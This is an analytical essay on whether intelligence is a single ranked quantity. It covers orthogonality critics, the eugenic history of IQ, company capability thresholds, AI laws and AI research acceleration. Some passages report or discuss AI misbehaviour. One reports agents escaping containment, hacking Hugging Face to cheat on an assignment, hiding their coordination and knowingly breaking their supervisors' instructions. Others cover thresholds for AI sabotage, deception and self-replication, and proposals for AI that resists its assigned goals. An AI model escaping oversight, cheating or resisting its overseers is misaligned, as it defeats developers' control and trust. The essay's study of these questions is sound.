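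Dung's evidence from real systems comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program to maximise a score its developers choose. Developers can train programs to do well on nearly any score, including badly chosen ones. Some video-game programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without playing the game as intended. This supports the orthogonality thesis for narrow skills. Dung left open whether training on nearly any score could also produce very broad abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to notice morally relevant facts may be closely linked to learning to notice relevant facts in general. If so, most very capable systems would acquire some moral sensitivity.

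Müller and Cannon found a missing premise, that understanding ethics doesn't guarantee good goals, but that premise is easy to defend. The argument has a larger gap between what is possible and what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of defending the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then reasoning as if it were probable. Bostrom's thesis is only about possibility, so estimating the probability requires evidence about how developers train AI and how often the training goes wrong.

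### Mitchell on common sense

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that intelligence and goals can be separated. *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019) responds to Russell, who had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate system decided to restore carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell thought Russell was imagining a machine with more social skill than any human but no common sense. She argued that emotions, desires and a sense of self are bound together in human intelligence, and that a machine's goals would develop along with its other qualities as it became part of human society, so nobody would simply "insert" them. She admitted that she couldn't prove this.

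In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell supported the claim with research on embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on the body. She cited findings that the brain systems for thought are closely linked to those for sensing and movement, and that many abstract concepts are based on bodily ones. She named Bostrom's thesis as an example of the belief in "pure intelligence", which she considered mistaken. But her evidence is about humans, and Chalmers had already warned that what occurs together in people may not do so in machines.

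Mitchell and Russell debated AI risk on a podcast in February 2021. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would lack common sense, so it would be wrong to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that powerful systems could have beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what "good" means. The post argues that Russell used "intelligence" to mean the power to steer the future, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to being helpful. If so, they could agree about the unmoved philosopher and disagree only about whether to call it intelligent.

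Mitchell's argument is strong against a machine that misunderstands its instructions. Language models have since acquired much common sense along with their other abilities, much as she expected. Like Pinker's argument about the dam, hers is weaker against a machine that understands what people want and pursues something else. However, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

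Heylighen, who had argued against Chalmers that intelligence depends on a body, has since given a reason why caring might come with understanding. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the relevant facts from an endless number. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and no computer could check them all. Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values together with human knowledge, and so never consider most absurd options. If a language model is asked to design a paperclip factory, he argues, it will not suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

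Heylighen may be right about how a model trained on human writing behaves by default. But a system could have a good sense of what is relevant without a sense of what is right, as a skilled burglar might. Dung also notes that commercial language models go through reinforcement learning after they are trained on human writing, and Heylighen himself warns that pressure to maximise a single score leads systems to exploit loopholes.

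### What later versions kept

Müller and Cannon's charge does not seem to have changed the premises of the risk argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still lists the orthogonality thesis as a premise and explains it in terms of an AI that is very good at means-ends reasoning, the sense of intelligence Bostrom gave in 2012. Swoboda and colleagues call Müller and Cannon's paper a rare scholarly case against existential risk from AI. Their own summary of the risk argument begins with the difficulty of specifying what people want and doesn't use the orthogonality thesis, but they don't present this as a response to the charge.

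Carlsmith's premises come closest to answering the charge. His "strategic awareness" already involves the wider view that Müller and Cannon found missing from instrumental intelligence, and it doesn't require the system to treat its goals as beyond question. But he named other critics, such as Pinker and Drexler.

Only Müller and Cannon made a clear concession. A LessWrong reader objected that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would. One of the two replied that they had meant "definitely", and that without this assumption the argument might have "a different shape".

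More recent criticism focuses on a different step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek power strongly enough to threaten humanity. That objection also applies to the unmoved philosopher, whose indifference to ethics is dangerous only if its goal also gives it a reason to act against people.

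## 2020 to 2025: Critics point to the history of ranking people by intelligence

Müller and Cannon asked what "intelligence" means in the argument about AI risk. Other critics argued that people have often used the idea of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Their argument is an explanation of why so many people find it natural to put minds, and then machines, on one scale. It makes no claim about how minds work, so it isn't a sixth version of the objection.

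The critics make separate claims about where the idea came from, what values it carries and who gains from it. These claims need different evidence, because an idea's past alone doesn't show whether it is harmful today or whether it serves the companies that use it.

### Masters by nature

The philosopher Stephen Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traced the link between intelligence and power back to Aristotle, who argued that people lacking reason are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans instead justified power by divine right or inheritance. Aristotle's argument returned from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talented rulers rather than hereditary ones and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton set out to show that mental ability is inherited, and coined the word "eugenics" for improving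 human populations by breeding.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed special education. American psychologists who supported eugenics then adapted it to rank everyone. One of them, Lewis Terman, predicted in 1916 that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Another, Carl Brigham, ranked races using the US Army's tests of 1.75 million recruits. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

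Cave was more tentative about how this history affects AI. He suggested that people in the West fear intelligent machines partly because their culture has long held that the more intelligent should rule. He thought this might also explain why affluent white men were the most vocal about superintelligence. In his account, they had justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so a cleverer machine would force them to give up either the position or the justification.

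This adds a historical account to Pinker's complaint that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But there is little evidence for it, since many of the best-known sceptics came from the same group.

A concept's origin doesn't settle whether a claim using it is true. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, and critics of the general factor rely on correlations as much as its defenders do. Cave accepted this point, took no side on the science of general intelligence, and said it would be "quixotic" to propose abandoning the word "intelligence".

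However, the history does weaken any case for AI risk that depends on the feeling that the cleverest will obviously rule. If people believe this because it once suited their rulers, the fact that it feels obvious is little evidence that it is true. Carlsmith's case doesn't depend on that feeling, because it gives a reason why a system that plans would seek power. Russell's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't either, since humans do control what happens to chimpanzees.

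Cave also objected to a 2014 claim by Hawking, Russell and two other scientists that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". He argued that this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, and quoted the g researcher Deary, who wrote that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or charisma. This is the "shifting meaning" objection again. A machine could have all the intelligence that tests measure and still lack the leadership and charisma that have helped people to gain power.

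### Fifty-two signatures

The clearest textual link between intelligence testing and AI is a 1994 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. She wrote it in response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that connected race with intelligence. *The Wall Street Journal* published it with the signatures of 52 researchers. Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign, and 48 explicitly refused.

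In 2007, Legg and Hutter cited the statement for the view that standard intelligence tests, properly used, "all measure approximately the same thing". They also quoted its definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and said that it obviously represented a fairly mainstream view. The word "obviously" was too strong, because nearly as many people had refused to sign the statement as had signed it.

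However, Legg and Hutter's definition and formula don't depend on the statement. They drew the definition from other definitions and discussed Gottfredson's only afterwards. They also acknowledged that a test can reflect the race, gender, culture or class of the person who made it.

The statement appeared again in 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck argued that the language model GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, report that an earlier version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from the statement. They say they told Bubeck about the statement's context, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition.

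A second source supports the first half of this account. In *Linda Gottfredson*, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) noted in April that the paper was built on Gottfredson's definition. Only Bender and Hanna explain the change, but their explanation is credible because they give Bubeck credit for making it.

Bender and Hanna concluded that discussions of intelligence, in people or machines, are "race science all the way down". The episode doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because whether GPT-4 can solve problems in mathematics, law and medicine doesn't depend on the definition in the introduction. It does show that a prominent research team could borrow a definition without knowing where it came from.

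Defenders of the risk argument can also reply, largely correctly, that most of their premises have nothing to do with human test scores. Critch and Krueger define their category of unstoppable technology without mentioning intelligence, and Yudkowsky mocked the idea of judging machines by IQ. But he also offered the common factor in IQ scores as a reason to expect powerful insights into thinking, so the reply doesn't apply to every argument that risk researchers have made.

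### The values in a definition

A definition that avoids IQ can still contain judgements about what matters. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argued that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes it and expresses approval, as calling it healthy does. They examined definitions of AGI and human-level AI for the choices behind them.

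OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That definition counts an accountant's job but not the work of someone looking after a parent at home. A system could also pass one proposed test of AGI and fail another. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework for measuring progress, leaves out physical tasks, while the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

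Most AI tests also score one system working alone, although people often solve problems in groups. If researchers scored how well systems work with others, they might build different systems and perhaps catch some harms before release.

These choices are like the choice of weights in the earlier three-skill example, which decided whether the lopsided machine or the human ranked higher. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such choices are unavoidable. They object that technical experts make them, often without saying so, and that the people most likely to be harmed have little influence over them.

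This criticism has less force when applied to a machine that is better than people at every skill. It also doesn't change the answer to a factual question, such as whether an AI can help to make a biological weapon, even though the decision to test for that reflects a judgement about what matters. The criticism is strongest when applied to the choice of tests, because a standard that suits the study of human extinction may be poor at showing whether a system treats disabled job applicants unfairly.

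Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also questioned the assumption, shared by Legg, Hutter and Bostrom, that intelligence is only a means to whatever goals an agent has. They suggested that intelligence could include judging which goals are worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon had used a similar idea to dispute the argument for AI risk, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues used it to ask what kind of AI people should build. They imagined AI that can dissent from the goals it is given and perhaps resist them.

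The two camps want different things here, and changing the definition of intelligence doesn't remove the trade-off. An AI that resists instructions because it disagrees with them is close to what many risk researchers fear, even if its reasons are good, but one that never does so will also obey a tyrant.

### Who gains from the word

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest form of the critique in 2024. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the builders. They also argue that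 the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres followed a set of people and movements, rather than the history of a concept as Cave had. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, Torres said that twentieth-century eugenicists had developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, and called it the backbone of the bundle. Gebru said she had expected a subtle link between eugenics and AGI but found a "direct" one, partly through reading Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI and wanted to create beings that would succeed humans.

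Even if this is right about Goertzel, it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Torres dates modern transhumanism to the late 1980s and early 1990s, but Turing had already spoken of machines taking control in 1951. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether the label is informative at all. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who share many of Gebru and Torres's concerns, listed those two among the sceptics who risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are.

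Bostrom is a good example of the problem. Torres described him as having ties to nearly every movement in the bundle. Yet, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, he denied that matching human intelligence requires "general" intelligence. A superintelligence, as he defines it, has to perform well in almost every field, but he left open what structure of abilities would make that possible.

The claim about who benefits has better evidence. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Meeting this definition would not show that a company had built a mind of any particular kind. Bender and Hanna argue that claims about conscious or superintelligent machines are mainly a way to sell AI, and find it odd that some investors fund a technology they say could end humanity.

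This is a reason to check what companies say about their own products, but not to dismiss the risk argument. A self-interested warning can be true, and acting on some warnings would cost the companies a lot of money. For example, Aguirre's proposal not to build systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence would rule out the product several of them are trying to make.

Gebru and Torres also made an argument that doesn't depend on this history. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, engineers can't properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety, though they can test a system with a specific application by standard methods. For example, testers can check whether a translation program is accurate, but they can't list everything that a system meant to do anything might do. Drexler had made much the same point. The Montreal AI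 Ethics Institute reports that Gebru and Torres also recommended well-defined, well-scoped systems.

### Two groups that rarely answer each other

Despite this agreement, the two sides have had little productive contact. Gebru told Truthdig that for years she could avoid effective altruists who worried about superintelligence, because most AI researchers thought their ideas were fringe. She said that became impossible once they were among the leading funders of companies such as Anthropic. Torres had spent many years among longtermists before becoming a critic, and so knew their arguments firsthand.

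The risk researchers Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogued their critics' arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*, including the claim that intelligence is only a messy collection of rules of thumb, each for its own task. They replied that a machine that had mastered all of our rules of thumb would still be dangerous. This is a good answer to the objection that intelligence is not a single ability, but it doesn't address how people have used the idea of intelligence to rank one another.

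Their survey also sorts sceptics by type of mistaken thinking, while Bender and Hanna treat much of what the other side says as marketing. Both explain why their opponents are wrong before examining whether they are, which makes it easier to skip the opponents' arguments.

Another reply is that many risk researchers already share the criticism of the term. Carlsmith called intelligence highly multi-dimensional, and Russell called an IQ race between humans and machines a misleading picture. But they objected that a single scale describes machines badly, while Cave objected to what the scale had done to people, and one can accept either criticism without having considered the other. Accepting Cave's criticism also doesn't require dismissing the risk. In *AI vs IQ*, a review of a collection of essays on the singularity, Cave wrote that he "used to be a sceptic" about the idea, largely because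 of the quasi-religious awe surrounding it.

The historical critique has not visibly changed a premise of the risk argument. Carlsmith, Critch and Krueger all built arguments that relied less on "intelligence", but none of them gave the concept's history as the reason. The best-documented response is the edit to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which was not an argument about catastrophe. The edit changed the paper's wording but kept its main claim. Risk researchers had little need to respond to criticism of the concept's origins, since none of their premises is about where it came from. They mostly avoided the harder question of who should decide which abilities and harms count.

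Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of co-authors pressed that question in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They asked researchers to set specific and varied goals, and to include more people in choosing them. Some people worried about AI risk had already become more specific for their own reasons. In 2018, Sotala replaced superintelligence with a short list of dangerous skills, but he drew up the list himself, and being more specific doesn't by itself give other people a say.

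## 2023 to 2026: Companies and lawmakers name specific dangerous capabilities

Since 2023, AI companies have written lists of dangerous skills, similar to Sotala's list, into their safety policies, and lawmakers have put some of the same items into statutes. The main tool is the capability threshold. A company names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, tests its models for it, and promises specific safeguards once a model has it. This process doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model is more intelligent than a person.

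*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of these policies set thresholds of this kind.

### Nine abilities to test for

The method goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which Toby Shevlane wrote with co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They started from the problem that the usual ways of building general-purpose models "tend to produce systems with both beneficial and harmful capabilities". For example, a developer who trains a model to write software may get one that can also break into other people's software.

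"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) listed nine abilities worth testing for: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. The paper also proposed testing whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. But its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Under that rule, a developer would still have to take precautions with such a model even if it behaved well in tests.

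Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, four months after the paper, and OpenAI followed in December.

### Help with a biological weapon

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it.

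The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities, which would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place, from designing the weapon to releasing it.

"Normally" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help its models give novices with the help available from 2021 tools, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A fixed baseline matters because if companies compared each model with the one before, every release might add only a little help, and the models could become catastrophically useful to a terrorist without any single one crossing the threshold.

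At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to use classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), exempt only trusted users from them, pay outsiders who find ways past them, and secure the model against theft. At the higher threshold, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

The middle step, testing, is the least settled. One common method, the uplift trial, compares people who do a task with the model's help to people who do it without. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned "concerning results" from such trials, in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic writes in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. So although the ability is fairly well defined, the company still has to use judgement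 to decide when a model has it.

Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

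OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each ability. The company doesn't release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out that a new model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The method was useful here because the company acted on its failure to show that the model was below the Critical level.

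### METR's October review

Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for misaligned AI, applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals independently and for subterfuge, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. This threshold depends partly on the role people give a system, so a model could cross it when people give it more responsibility.

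Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that this risk was low. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

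The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. The finding still poses a problem for a policy based on thresholds, because a low rating that depends on models lacking an ability no longer holds once they gain it. Under Anthropic's policy, the safety case can rest heavily on limited abilities at first, but should include other evidence as the risk gets harder to rule out.

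### Levels of AGI

Companies also tried to describe overall progress without a single scale. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers.

| Level | Performance compared with skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median |
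| Expert | Better than about 90% |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general form. The protein-folding program AlphaFold counts as superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 counts as general but only "emerging". A brilliant chess program like Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter used as an example, can therefore get a high mark for performance without being called generally intelligent.

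The weighting of skills matters again in the rule for general systems, which have to reach a level on *most* mental tasks. Take the machine that scores 9, 2 and 5 for programming, persuasion and planning, and suppose that the human's 5, 5 and 5 is the median for skilled adults. The machine matches or beats the human on two skills out of three, so it counts as competent and general. If the examiners split persuasion into speaking and writing, and the machine is poor at both, it passes only two out of four and no longer qualifies. Morris and colleagues knew that their levels needed an agreed set of tasks, but they didn't supply one. They also noticed that a system might learn a great deal of chemistry before it learned much ethics, a danger that an overall level would hide.

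### What the laws regulate

GovAI says the company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Lawmakers must also decide which systems a law covers, and they have chosen quite different rules.

| Law or bill | Which systems | Which dangers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that have "high-impact capabilities" | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
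| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, through listed kinds of conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act | After amendments, close to California's | After amendments, close to California's |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches humans broadly, or that could disempower humanity | The existence of such a system |

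The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition compares models only with one another, so regulators don't need to place them on a human scale. But the comparison group changes with every new model, which is partly why Legg and Hutter had rejected IQ-style measures. As a practical shortcut, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

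California's law also uses computing power to determine which models it covers, but it defines catastrophic risk by specific harms. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

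Computing power is appealing mainly because it is easy to count, but it is an unreliable guide to danger. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10^25, far below California's threshold.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes back to comparing machines with humans. Its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The other is a system able "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

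The first definition is much looser than Good's, which required a machine to surpass people at everything. Current models already match people at a broad range of tasks on many readings of that phrase, and a court would have to choose a reading with up to 20 years in prison at stake. The objection that minds have no single ranking is strong here, because developers need to know what the law prohibits before they build it. The second definition resembles Critch and Krueger's "prepotent" AI. It describes the outcome people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

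The bill also relies on specific abilities. According to the summary, it directs a new federal agency to watch for dangerous ones, such as subverting shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks. The bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason. A list of traits is easier to enforce than either definition, but it makes the ban more likely to cover systems nobody would call superintelligent.

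### When AI does the AI research

Many risk arguments now treat the ability to automate AI research as more important than other abilities. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company that automates first programming and then AI research, and uses its automated researchers to build systems better than people at every mental task. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI able to do all the work of AI research could plausibly set off accelerating progress even without more hardware.

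AI research fills the role of Chalmers's G, the ability that amplifies itself. Anthropic's policy also contains the rest of his argument. One reason it gives for this threshold is that faster AI research could make all the other listed threats, which correspond to Chalmers's H, "develop very quickly". The policy assumes this link, which is plausible for hacking but less obvious for weapons that have to be made in a laboratory.

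A company reaches Anthropic's threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if progress has doubled, or is about to, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Progress has doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the earlier rate. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a doubled year has to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

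That takes far more than twice the research. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, added that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up, so tripling the pace of discovery takes about nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she guessed that AI was making researchers at Anthropic about ten times as productive.

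So Thorstad's bottlenecks reduce a tenfold gain in labour to a twofold gain in progress, but they haven't prevented the acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

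METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's unpublished figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Three weeks earlier, METR had attributed the low risk of misalignment mainly to limited capabilities.

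In the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better ones. Applying such limits requires measuring the speed of progress, which brings back the single scale. Anthropic's threshold is meant to identify one specific ability, but it depends on a measure of general ability. It refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", and the published measurement behind METR's estimate is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Expressing the speed-up in years avoids some of Chalmers's trouble with units, but someone still has to decide which tests go into the index and how to project the old trend forward.

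### Why companies turned to lists

Sotala drew up his list of abilities partly to answer the people who said that intelligence is not one thing. That is the one documented link between their objection and the turn to specific abilities, which seems to vindicate them. Shevlane and colleagues didn't present their list as a reply to Pinker or Kelly. One of them, Ben Garfinkel, had helped write the parody about supersized machines, so he knew the objection and thought little of it.

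They gave the arrival of general-purpose models as the reason. A model trained on much of the internet might have learned something useful about biological weapons without anyone intending it, so it needs a test that a chess program does not. Another reason was that specific abilities can be measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that an ability must meet before OpenAI counts it as relevant to risk, including that it is measurable. Anthropic likewise focuses on AI research partly because it is easier to assess than research in other fields. Regulation explains less about how the method began, because the first company policies came before the Californian and New York laws, but it gives companies a reason to keep using it.

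Companies would have needed thresholds for specific capabilities even if everyone had agreed that intelligence was a single quantity. A safety team can't tell from an intelligence score of 140 whether to block questions about anthrax. And if the objection had persuaded these companies and lawmakers, they probably wouldn't have returned so readily to overall measures, as Anthropic did with aggregate capabilities and Sanders and Casar did with human-level performance. The premises of many risk arguments did change, but the objection seems to have been a minor cause.

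The objection is more likely to have influenced *Levels of AGI*. Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier accounts of AGI and separated generality from performance because people kept conflating them. That concern is close to the complaint that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts. Their framework is a way to measure progress, though, not an argument that AI is dangerous.

### What a list leaves out

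A list of dangerous capabilities protects only against the dangers its writers thought of. Shevlane and colleagues admitted that nobody can anticipate every route to extreme harm, and that a model may get the skills it lacks from people or from other AI systems. Companies also disagree about what to list. Manipulation came first on Sotala's list, but in 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework, while Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own.

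Combinations of capabilities are even harder to assess. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker working alone has a 50% chance of completing each one. The whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. A model that raises the chance at each step to 70% might not look alarming on any single test, but the attack would now succeed about 17% of the time. Anthropic's higher biological threshold addresses this problem within one field because it covers the whole process from design to release. Nothing similar covers a plan that requires a mix of hacking, persuasion and money.

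An incident in 2026 shows how skills can combine. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A test of one agent's hacking ability would not have measured the coordination or the attempts to hide it.

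Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI's abilities are likely to remain uneven. For example, developers can more easily train a system on tasks whose results are easy to check, and many jobs depend on context the system doesn't have. She therefore warned against planning around a single moment when AI passes humans, and wanted people to prepare for a long period in which systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

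This supports testing abilities one by one, but it is awkward for any threshold that is met only when AI can do a whole job. Even within AI research, OpenAI has found that its agents succeed far more often at some tasks than at others. Zinner reports that Anthropic's newest model in November, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Anthropic could still declare that it had reached the threshold because a faster pace of progress also counted, and systems that couldn't do the whole job had already helped to raise that pace.

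## 2023 to 2026: Tests of whether AI abilities rise together

A single number for overall progress, like the one Anthropic uses, is much more informative if the abilities behind it rise together. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether they do, using methods psychologists developed for people. Chalmers could only raise the question about imaginary machines, but researchers can now compare hundreds of real ones.

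### One number from a table of scores

The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then works out how much of the variation a single number per model can reproduce. These are invented scores, in per cent, for four models:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 |

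Coding correlates at 0.8 with both maths and reading, while maths and reading correlate at 0.4. Principal component analysis rescales the scores so that each test has the same spread, then finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. In this table, coding gets slightly more weight than the other two tests, and the sum captures 78% of the variation. Most of the rest is in the difference between maths and reading scores, on which B stands out. If the three tests were uncorrelated, no weighted sum could capture more than a third of the variation.

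The first component captures at least (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K of the variation, where K is the number of tests and r is their average correlation. Here r is 0.67, which also gives 78%.

Factor analysis, the psychologists' usual method, is similar but accounts only for the variation the tests share, so its percentages tend to be lower. Both methods can find patterns in noise when there are few models, so careful researchers also shuffle each column at random and check that the real table gives a much higher percentage than the shuffled ones.

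### Three factors or one

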